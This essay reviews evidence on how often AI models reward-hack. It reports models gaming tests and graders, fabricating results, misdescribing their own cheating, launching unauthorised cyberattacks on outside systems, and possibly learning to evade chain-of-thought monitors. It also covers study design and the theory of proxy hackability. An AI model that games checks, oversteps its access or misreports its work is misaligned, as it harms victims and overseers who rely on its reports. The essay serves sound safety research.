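People who say that hacking gets worse with capability may mean that hacks become more frequent, more sophisticated or more harmful. These can change in different directions. Suppose one model hacks 10 tasks in 100 by hard-coding the answers, and each hack takes a developer an hour to fix. A later model hacks only 5, but one of those hacks takes down another company's servers, which takes 500 hours to fix. The later model hacks half as often but causes about 50 times as much repair work.

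Only the frequency of hacks is directly relevant to whether most natural proxies are adequate. Sophistication matters indirectly, because designers are less likely to notice and fix a hack that takes many steps. The harm hacks cause affects how low the failure rate needs to be.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they hack more often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the review, has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It has no obvious reason to play down reward hacking, so the review's caution about frequency deserves some weight.

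In two of Rogero's early examples, the CoastRunners boat and the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object, a simple agent found a high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. In a 2026 example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then tried to find the answers online and decode them. Anthropic documented two successes and 16 failures. But the hacks have become more sophisticated partly because the tests allow more, since the CoastRunners agent could only drive a boat and Opus 4.6 had access to the internet.

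Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. One such attack can do more harm than many hard-coded answers, so total harm could rise even if reward hacking became rarer.

### Rates from 2025

METR published some of the best-known figures on reward hacking in June 2025, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked in 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (as recounted in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026).

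In its pre-release assessment of o3, METR had found a much lower rate, with attempts at reward hacking in between 1 and 2 per cent of all runs on RE-Bench and HCAST, a suite of more general tasks, combined. A combined rate must lie between the rates for its parts, so if o3 was already hacking about 30 per cent of its RE-Bench runs, its rate on HCAST must have been below 2 per cent.

The gap may depend on whether the scoring function is visible to the model. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that METR's hacking rates reached 100 per cent on some RE-Bench tasks where it was visible. The same model's measured hacking rate can therefore be very low or very high, depending on the tasks.

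*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs of past evaluations for cheating. A language model found suspicious cases, and people then checked each apparent success. The resulting figures are lower bounds. Cheating produced a passing solution in 0.3 per cent of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, models passed by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1 per cent of logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2 per cent. The highest figure was 4.8 per cent, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability.

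CAISI's breakdown by model shows no simple relation between capability and hacking. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, solved puzzles by finding answers online, and they did so only four times in total. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests, while GPT-5 passed none that way. On CVE-Bench, even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, passed by overloading a server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Several models exploited the same few CVE-Bench tasks, which suggests that flaws in those tasks mattered more than the model's capability.

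Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle without solving it, and none succeeded. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. METR's pre-release figure for o3 counts attempts, while Hamin and Edelman's figures count successes, so a direct comparison would be misleading.

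### Rates from 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wants. In one, the model acts as a sales assistant that has to record confirmed sales, but the valid sales fall short of its quota. It games the task if it records an invalid sale to reach the quota. Every leading model they tested gamed some tasks in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often.

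They also compared four pairs of open-weight models to study the effect of training. In each pair, developers had made the later model by training the earlier one further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The increase for DeepSeek's pair was 56 per cent, which would take a rate of 10 per cent to 15.6 per cent. The later model in that pair is R1, whose progress in mathematics and coding is part of the optimists' case. Training on a reward can apparently improve a model's mathematics and still leave it more likely to game other tasks.

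Some of this increase may come from the later models being more able to cheat, rather than more inclined to. The earlier models struggled more in the more complicated settings and sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat. Gaming rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, and the developers had trained all the later models partly on coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not inspect most of the training, so they don't know whether the models learned to exploit flawed rewards or picked up a general style of reasoning that also helps with gaming.

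METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on harder tasks, those that would take a person at least eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, according to figures from METR that Rogero quotes. METR (2026) describes MirrorCode as recreating complex programs without access to their source code.

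Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts in 21 text games, including Sudoku and Battleship. They gave each model a simulated file system that might contain the solution, the game's code with a bug in it, or the opponent's instructions. A program recorded each use of a shortcut. Twelve models used one in 17.2 per cent of three-game sessions on average, ranging from 8.5 per cent for gpt-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for grok-4.1-fast. Because the researchers planted the flaws, these rates don't measure how common flaws are in ordinary tasks. The instructions didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues concede that a model may sometimes open one out of curiosity.

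In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

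METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. When it excluded the runs with detected cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so it must have classed every attempt at them as cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect the rate of detected cheating.

Cursor reported that month on 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, Rogero notes. A model reviewed the attempts and judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. CAISI had found successful code lookup in only 0.1 per cent of its SWE-bench Verified logs. The two figures don't show a 600-fold increase over half a year, because the benchmarks and models were different, Cursor's percentage leaves out failed attempts, and Cursor relied on a model's verdict where CAISI had people check the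 successes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models cheated in some attempts. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates for two of them, 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

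### Harder tasks

Difficulty explains some of the variation in these rates. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. They ran five models ten times at each level. Most models used the planted shortcuts more often as the puzzles got harder. Rogero cites a similar result from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where some models that did not hack on standard tasks hacked on harder versions.

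AISI found an extreme case when it accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

A simple model shows how capability and difficulty might interact. Suppose a language model looks for an exploit only when it can't solve a task honestly. Let s be its chance of solving the task honestly, and e its chance of finding and using an exploit if it can't. The hacking rate is then

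h = (1 − s)e.

A weak model that solves 20 per cent of its tasks (s = 0.2) and exploits 10 per cent of the rest (e = 0.1) hacks 8 per cent of all its tasks. A stronger model might have s = 0.8 and e = 0.3. It would hack only 6 per cent, although it is three times as likely to exploit a task it can't solve. If its developers then give it harder tasks, so that s falls to 0.2 while e stays at 0.3, it will hack 24 per cent.

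This helps the opponents' case about training more than their case about fixed benchmarks. Developers may drop training tasks that have become too easy, so the tasks in use can stay hard even as models improve and get better at finding exploits.

Real models don't always try the honest method first, and harder tasks can also be harder to cheat on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports lower hacking rates on hard LeetCode programming problems than on HumanEval, an easier set. Among the LeetCode attempts that passed the visible tests after reinforcement learning, 14 per cent were cheats for one small model and 10 per cent for two others. The harder problems probably made hacks harder to carry out, so e fell as well as s. Roth and colleagues also found less hacking when their shortcuts were harder to reach.

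Longer tasks can also raise the rate of hacking. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the planted answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of discovering a shortcut in each game, it would discover one in 18 per cent of ten-game sessions. As evaluators move to longer tasks, the share of runs with a hack could therefore rise even if the models behaved the same way at each step.

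### Comparing weaker and stronger models

The simple formula may also explain why studies disagree about capability. In *ImpossibleBench*, researchers altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass, which makes s zero for every model. Differences between models then depend only on their tendency and ability to exploit the tests. According to *Background*, from the US standards agency NIST, more capable models generally cheated more often, and some leading ones cheated in most cases. Rogero notes that the Claude models were an exception.

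*SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend on coding tasks that models could solve honestly. It uses the gap between a model's scores on visible and hidden tests as a measure of hacking, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as a rough measure of capability. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps, though no model had a gap of zero.

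This measure doesn't distinguish hacking from incompetence. A weak model that honestly tries to build a program may pass the visible tests but fail on other cases, as some patches did in METR's study of project maintainers. SpecBench is good evidence that stronger models write code that generalises better, but weaker evidence that they cheat less.

Roth and colleagues measured both hacking and the share of games each model won when it did not hack, a rough measure of skill. Across their 12 models, the correlation between the two was 0.33, but it falls to 0.08 without gemma-4-31b-it, the weakest player. AISI also saw no clear trend between capability and hacking among its five models. It suggests that hacking depends not only on capability but also on the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well.

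The exceptions in other studies fit this explanation. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general trend, but its exception was Claude. If capability alone determined the rate of hacking, the exception would not be a different developer's models in each study. The evidence does support a narrower version of the objection, that a stronger model is more likely to hack a task it can't solve honestly, unless its training discourages this.

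### Instructions

Telling a model not to hack sometimes works. METR tried several additions to a task on which o3 usually hacked. The results, as reproduced by Rogero, are below.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

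None of these instructions made much difference. The published rates are all multiples of 5, which suggests that METR made few attempts with each prompt, so the differences may be due to chance.

Later experiments had better results. Roth and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the rules of a game, told the model to follow them, or explicitly forbade hacking. All five models hacked less as the instructions became stricter, but none stopped altogether. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when threatened.

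Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models the exact exploit to avoid, such as hard-coding the test cases. Hacking rates fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Rates dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less on programming problems that contained an incorrect test. The researchers point out that real developers won't know all the possible exploits in advance, so they can't write such specific instructions.

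They also tried giving models an alternative to gaming the task. In one setting, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. A model gamed the task if it made up a summary without mentioning the empty file. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of gaming fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for all the others. A similar option worked less well for the programming problems.

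These results support the optimists, because adding an instruction is much easier than rebuilding a grader. But the results come from finished models that can follow instructions. Further training with a reward that still reinforces cheating could teach a model to ignore the instruction.

### Explaining a fall in the rate

Some evidence suggests that newer models hack less. Barber and Denain remarked that models had improved over the past year. Roth and colleagues compared OpenAI models on the same games and found hacking rates of 16.0 per cent for o3, 23.3 per cent for gpt-5-codex and 8.5 per cent for the more recent gpt-5.4.

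When a reported hacking rate falls, the tasks may have become harder to exploit, the models may be less inclined to exploit them, or evaluators may be missing more of the hacks. Roth and colleagues' comparison largely rules out changes in the tasks or the detection, because it gave every model the same planted shortcuts and recorded their use with the same program.

Their results for each type of shortcut suggest the improvement was narrow. When the file system contained the solution to a game, o3 read it in 29.1 per cent of sessions and gpt-5.4 never did. When the game's code contained a bug, o3 exploited it in 35 per cent of sessions and gpt-5.4 in 28 per cent. That difference could easily be chance, since each model had at most 25 sessions. OpenAI may have trained its newer model not to read answer files without making it much less likely to exploit bugs. The model might also have recognised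 the answer file as a trap.

The hacking rates that developers publish in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, are harder to interpret. Anthropic has measured hacking by its Claude models with its own classifiers and with hidden tests, but Roth and colleagues note that the classifiers aren't public. If a newer card shows a lower rate, outsiders can't run the same classifiers on both models to check whether the behaviour changed. Newer models also don't always look better in these documents. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

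Counting both attempts and successes helps distinguish the explanations. CAISI's scoring system made editing the test files useless, but models still tried it. Better graders like this one reduce successful cheating but may not reduce attempts, whereas a better-trained model should try to cheat less often.

Weaker detection can look like better training, since both reduce the number of hacks that evaluators see. If a model hacks 20 per cent of tasks and evaluators catch four hacks in five, they report a rate of 16 per cent. If the next model hacks just as often but evaluators catch only two hacks in five, the reported rate falls to 8 per cent.

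Models' own accounts of what they did are not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Many had also written nothing about it in their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before acting, so a monitor that depended on these notes would miss many of AISI's cases. Thaman, however, found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of hacking episodes, so the usefulness of the notes seems to vary between models and tests.

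METR found Sol's high rate reassuring in one respect. Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, and OpenAI had found and reported incidents of its own, so METR thought OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train on the chain of thought, since punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. An outside evaluator can't determine whether they have by testing a model before release; it would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

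### From evaluations to training

Most of these rates come from evaluations of finished models, where nothing reinforces a successful hack. An exploit that appears in 1 per cent of evaluation runs could become common after long training on the same task. But developers can watch a long training run and fix its graders, while an evaluator may discover a loophole only after the test is over.

Evaluation tasks may also differ from ordinary work. Rogero cites a Transluce study that checked transcripts of people using coding assistants for cases where the assistant falsely claimed success or tried to weaken monitoring or review. Both were common, and the study rated the behaviour as severe in nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts. These assistants were working for real users, but the study did not measure how often they exploited a reward.

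The rates also measure how many attempts are hacked, while the dispute about proxies is over how many rewards fail. A model that hacks 10 per cent of its attempts might hack the same tenth of tasks every time, or it might occasionally hack every task. METR's rates of 100 per cent on certain RE-Bench tasks and CAISI's repeated exploits on CVE-Bench suggest that hacks cluster on tasks with obvious flaws. If hacks do cluster this way, the model has hacked about 10 per cent of the rewards. If they are spread evenly, every reward has an exploit that the model occasionally finds, and further training could make hacking common on every task.

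## The central disagreement: how often, counted over what

The two sides can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether reward hacking is common, because they divide the number of hacks by different totals. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters found 9 high-scoring policies for simulated humanoids unnatural. Those 9 were 13 per cent of all 67 policies but 100 per cent of the high scorers. The rewards for walking and for crawling both gave high scores to unnatural movement, so the rate per reward function is two out of two. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

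### Four things to count

A first-draft reward function is the rule its designer writes before any testing. A shipped reward function is the version used to train the finished system, after any repairs. A training run is the whole process that produces one model, and may use one reward function or many thousands. An attempt is one try at a single task, such as a game or a patch.

In a game, a run and its reward function usually succeed or fail together. OpenAI Five trained on one hand-weighted reward, so asking whether the run went wrong was much the same as asking whether the reward did. In language-model training the two come apart. If each grader in a run has a chance r of being hacked, independently of the others, the chance that a run with N graders contains at least one hack is

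1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

R1-Zero trained on about 208,000 questions. Even if the chance of a hack were only 1 in 100,000 per question, a run of that size would have an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one.

It isn't always clear how many reward functions a training run has. One simple rule checked all of R1-Zero's boxed mathematics answers, so a flaw in that rule could be counted as one bad reward function or as a bad grader for every mathematics question.

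### One run, four rates

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 graders, and 240 of the first drafts are exploitable. Three rounds of repair each fix half of the remaining exploitable graders, which leaves 30. The model then attempts every task 16 times. On each of the 30 tasks with a faulty grader, it exploits the grader in 60 per cent of its attempts.

| Unit | Total | Exploitable or hacked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
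| First-draft graders | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| Shipped graders | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Attempts | 16,000 | 288 | 1.8% |
| Training runs | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The run will almost certainly contain a hack. Even if the model attempted each task only once, the chance that it never hacked would be 0.4³⁰, or about one in a trillion. An optimist can truthfully call hacking rare, because 97 per cent of the shipped graders are sound and more than 98 per cent of attempts are honest. But every run like this one produces a model that has earned reward by cheating, so an opponent can also truthfully call hacking universal.

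The 1.8 per cent figure assumes that the developer spreads attempts evenly across tasks. If the exploitable tasks got five times as many attempts as the others, perhaps because they looked hard and the developer kept returning to them, 8 per cent of attempts would be hacks.

The share of rewarded attempts that are hacks may matter more for what the model learns than the share of all attempts, because training reinforces attempts that earn a reward. If honest attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time, the run has about 1,571 honest successes and 288 hacks, so hacks make up 15 per cent of reinforced attempts. METR's figure of at least 16 per cent on harder tasks was also a share of this kind, since METR counted only successful runs.

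The right unit depends on the decision. First drafts are the ones to look at when estimating how much work a new reward will need. Someone buying finished graders should look at the failure rate among shipped graders. A monitoring team can use the rate per attempt to estimate how many cases to expect. Anyone worried that a model has learned to cheat at all should count by run.

### Figures that do not add up

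Published figures often mix these units. In the June 2026 version of his audit of coding tasks, Rajan cites four measurements as evidence that a substantial fraction of such tasks don't measure what they appear to. He acknowledges that the measurements have different denominators, but the differences are large enough to weaken the argument.

One measurement is his own count of exploitable graders, 14 of 49 on SWE-bench Verified, though his later version gives 22 per cent for the same attacker. OpenAI's 59.4 per cent mostly reflects tests that reject correct work in a sample of hard problems. Wang and colleagues report a count of 45 exploits, not a rate. The last measurement is a difference between two pass rates. None of them can confirm another's estimate of how many graders accept wrong work.

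The number of graders found to be exploitable depends on the attacker and its budget, and this is true even of Rajan's rate. A single round of attacks broke 9 of the 49 tasks, and two further rounds, in which the attacker learned from its failures, broke 5 more. On R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, just one exploit per task broke 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

Rajan cautions that a grader's accepting wrong work doesn't show that models would produce any. To test whether they do, he compared how often each of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed the 14 exploitable tasks and the 35 others, comparing only tasks that human developers had rated equally hard. On average, the submissions' pass rate was 14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks. He reads this as a sign that models do produce wrong patches that pass.

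The gap is suggestive, but the exploitable tasks may be easier in ways that the developers' ratings missed. The gap was 26 points before the adjustment for difficulty, so difficulty accounts for a good deal of it. Rajan's confidence interval of 12 to 16 points is also too narrow, because all 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks, and adding more submissions can't remove the uncertainty from having so few tasks. For a single submission, the margin of error on a comparison of 14 tasks with 35 is up to about 30 points.

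### Which past rewards resemble the next one

Even if people agreed on a unit, they would still have to choose which cases to count. Suppose a company wants to train a model to draft contracts, with another language model grading the drafts. The company could estimate its chance of failure from every reward written in earnest, from rewards for language models only, or from rewards in which one model grades another's work on long documents. The new reward belongs to all three groups, and their failure rates may be very different.

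Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arises whenever the probability of something changes with how one classifies it. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, although people usually see it as a difficulty for the view that they are frequencies. So an optimist can't avoid it by presenting "most proxies work" as a personal judgement rather than a statistic.

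A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. If only 12 past rewards were for long documents graded by a model, and none of the 12 failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The failure rate of a broad class with thousands of members can be estimated precisely, but it is less relevant to the new case.

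One reason to doubt that old cases resemble new ones is that models have become more capable. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a blog post, argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them. Its author expects the rate of a difficult hack to jump when models become able to carry it out, and leaves open what further gains in capability would do. If this is right, a long record without hacking in models below that level of capability is almost no evidence about models above it.

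Models also differ in ways that capability doesn't explain. In two-player games with planted shortcuts, Roth and colleagues found that the hacking rate depended mainly on which model was playing, and hardly at all on how the prompt described the opponent. A track record with one developer's models may therefore be a poor guide to another's, even on the same tasks.

The food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues is a small example of the effect of task length. The same rewards failed more often when the food and water were further apart, and grid size may have mattered too. The first 12 participants worked on a grid where the longest trip took 16 steps, and 8 of their rewards (67 per cent) failed in the opposite-corner layout. The researchers saw them struggling and shrank the grid for the other 18, cutting the longest trip to 9 steps, and 8 of those rewards (44 per cent) failed. With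 groups this small, the difference could be chance.

Ease of checking is harder to allow for, because it affects which failures get recorded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion for humanoids had a correlation of only 0.26 with the benchmark's score. When people can't easily tell whether an agent succeeded, a low recorded failure rate may mean either that few rewards failed or that people missed many of the failures.

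These changes mostly favour the opponents, since developers are applying reinforcement learning to stronger models and to longer tasks that are harder to check. But teams now routinely remove version histories and protect test files, and some train their models not to cheat. A class that includes old, unprotected graders could therefore overstate the risk for a new grader.

### Unequal harms

A rate treats every hack alike, but a company has reason to care about cost. Let p be the share of rewards that agents hack, u the chance that nobody notices a hack in time, H the harm done by an unnoticed hack and R the cost of repairing one that somebody notices. The expected cost per reward is

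p[uH + (1 − u)R].

Suppose H is 1,000 hours of work and R is 2 hours. A simulated robot might hack 40 per cent of its rewards, but designers would miss only 1 hack in 100 because the robot would be falling over or spinning in circles. The expected loss is about 5 hours per reward. A model that handles company accounts might hack only 2 per cent of its rewards, but designers might miss half of those hacks. The expected loss is then about 10 hours per reward, twice the robot's, even though the model hacks a twentieth as often.

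The calculation explains why an optimist can accept a high first-draft rate while an opponent worries about a low residual rate. It also shows that they would mainly have to argue about u and H. Catalogues of hacks are little help in estimating u, because they contain only the hacks that somebody noticed.

The formula assumes that hacking that does little harm will stay that way, which may be false for language models. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of hacking that did only minor harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. When the examples included only tasks without oversight, successful hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The larger of two versions of GPT-4.1 was affected more.

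If this happens in ordinary training, the harm of a trivial hack includes whatever it teaches the model to do elsewhere, so H can be large even for a botched unit test. But the tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, which makes behaviour more likely to carry over between them. The models also learned by imitating examples of hacking, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to find the hack itself, and honest successes are also rewarded.

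### A study that would measure the rate

Argument alone can't settle how often earnest rewards fail, but a well-designed experiment could narrow the range of estimates. The experimenters would list jobs that people want done, then draw tasks from the list at random before checking whether they were easy to score. This would remove the selection for easily scored tasks that affects published environments.

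Experienced designers would then write a reward for each task. The researchers would pay them for agents that do the job well, and wouldn't tell them that the study was about hacking, because people who expect loopholes write more defensive rewards. The researchers would keep every first draft and final version, so they could measure both the first-draft rate and the residual rate on the same set of designs.

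A separate panel would have to define the true objective beforehand, including the lowest acceptable result. Otherwise designers could decide afterwards that whatever the agent did was roughly what they had wanted. The panel would also need measurements that don't depend on watching a video, such as the force a care robot applies. For qualities that only people can judge, it would have to check that its members agreed. The two raters of the simulated robots were highly confident in only 60 per cent of their naturalness ratings for manipulation tasks and 47 per cent for patient care.

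The researchers would train agents of several capability levels on each reward, with several runs at each level. An agent would count as a hacker only if it scored highly on the reward but fell below the panel's threshold. Agents that failed to learn would go into a separate column. The researchers would publish every result, including those for rewards the designers abandoned.

Nobody appears to have published a study with all these features. The closest is the experiment by Booth and colleagues, which fixed the true objective in advance and reported on all 30 designers. To motivate them, the researchers paid a $10 bonus on top of the $40 fee to those whose agents finished in the top ten. But the participants, nearly all of them students, had to think aloud in front of an experimenter. The researchers also judged each reward by its best possible policy, so they measured how many rewards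 were exploitable rather than how many agents would hack. They warn that their method doesn't easily extend to tasks whose true objective is hard to state, which are the tasks where designers most need proxies.

Other experiments have used parts of the design. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* asked 14 robotics experts to write driving rewards and revise them over four rounds. The researchers judged the resulting behaviour by seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping, which were not among the features the experts used to build their rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL (2025)*, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of another person, who knew the objective. They did so with and without a measure of how well each reward matched that person's preferences. Both studies tested a tool for designers, and neither trained agents at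 several levels of capability to see which rewards they would hack.

The cost need not be prohibitive. Building sixty graders and training three models on each would cost around $550,000 at the prices Barber and Denain report, which are up to $2,000 to build a grader and about $2,400 per training run. The training price comes from much larger runs, so the true cost could be quite different. A laboratory could learn much of this from its own records if it has kept the first drafts of its graders.

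### What sixty rewards could show

Suppose the study tested 60 rewards and none failed. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent, so the researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 5 per cent. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n for n cases without a failure, so lowering it to 1 per cent would take 300 rewards with no failures.

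Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Here, if the panel would have caught only half of all hacks, finding none in 60 rewards puts the limit at about 10 per cent instead of 5. A short training run might also end before the agent found an exploit that a commercial run would reach.

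If 3 of 60 rewards failed, the 95 per cent range for the failure rate would be about 1 to 14 per cent, and if 30 failed, it would be 37 to 63 per cent. Sixty rewards are therefore enough to tell whether hacking is rare or common, but not to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 5. In the food-and-water experiment, 16 of 30 rewards failed, which gives a range of roughly 36 to 70 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether most such rewards fail.

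Running more episodes doesn't make up for testing too few rewards. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from only 15 environments. If each environment had a single reward and none of the 15 were hacked, the failure rate among rewards could still be as high as 18 per cent, however many episodes the agents played.

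Shihab also relied on an automatic detector. By his figures, 78 per cent of the episodes it flagged were real hacks, and it caught 82 per cent of the real ones. Such a detector can badly overstate a low rate. If those figures came from a sample in which 10 per cent of episodes were hacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 2.5 per cent of the episodes without hacks. In a sample with a true rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 3.3 per cent of all episodes, and three-quarters of those flags would be false alarms.

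### What each side predicts

Neither side seems to have published a numerical forecast for a study like this, but their arguments imply different results. Optimists should expect agents to hack a small minority of first-draft rewards and very few final versions. Most hacks should be obvious from watching the agent, and a stronger agent given the same reward should usually do the job better.

Opponents should expect a high rate of hacking in first-draft rewards that falls as designers repair them. The remaining hacks should disproportionately be ones the designers had missed. Opponents should also expect some rewards that looked adequate with weaker agents to fail with stronger ones, perhaps abruptly. Because the researchers would test every agent on the same rewards, they could see this directly instead of comparing different models on different benchmarks.

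If agents at every level hacked fewer than 5 per cent of first drafts, it would be hard to maintain the opponents' claim that selection and repair explain the record of success. If the strongest agents hacked more than half of the final versions, the optimistic view would be false as stated. A result in between, such as 30 per cent of first drafts and 3 per cent of final versions, would fit both accounts of the past. The dispute would then depend on whether the rate for final versions rose from the weakest agents to the strongest, and on how much harm those hacks did.

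## What theory and small-scale experiments say about the rate

Theorists have worked out which proxies an agent could hack in principle, and experimenters have counted failures among proxies that they generated at random, deliberately made flawed, or took from standard benchmarks. One theorem implies that almost every proxy is hackable, but in about four out of five cases in the largest experiment, optimising the proxy harder never reduced the true reward.

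### Which proxies an agent could hack

Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing pairs of policies. Let P be a policy's expected score on the proxy and T its expected true score. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, X and Y, with

P(X) < P(Y) and T(X) > T(Y).

An agent that moved from X to Y would gain proxy reward and lose true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

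Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans or leaves each room, it has eight possible policies, and none of them earns more proxy reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. The proxy is therefore unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms.

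The two-room reward also becomes hackable if the robot's policy can be stochastic, meaning that it leaves some choices to chance. Suppose policy X always cleans the attic and the kitchen, so its true score is 2 and its proxy score is 1. Policy Y always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time, so it scores 1.5 on both. Y therefore scores higher than X on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

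Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy is hackable. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole episode. Scale both rewards so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. (If the rewards have different best policies, those two policies are already a hackable pair, and the same goes for the worst.) Take any policy on which the rewards disagree, say with a true score of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.4. Tossing a fair coin between the best and worst policies averages 0.5 on both rewards, which is higher than this policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. For any other disagreement, a coin with suitable odds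 also gives a hackable pair.

The proof is harder for agents that can't remember the result of a coin toss, but the conclusion is the same. It also holds among policies that are close to the best under the proxy, so the theorem still applies if a designer assumes that training will find a policy that scores well on it.

Finite sets of policies are different because the agent can't form every mixture. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs but their theorem leaves out: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less.

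Along a straight line, any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat. A proxy that isn't constant must then rank the policies either in the same order as the true reward does or in exactly the opposite order. Two policies always lie on one line, so the original theorem fails for any pair with different true rewards. This minor correction doesn't affect the broader conclusions.

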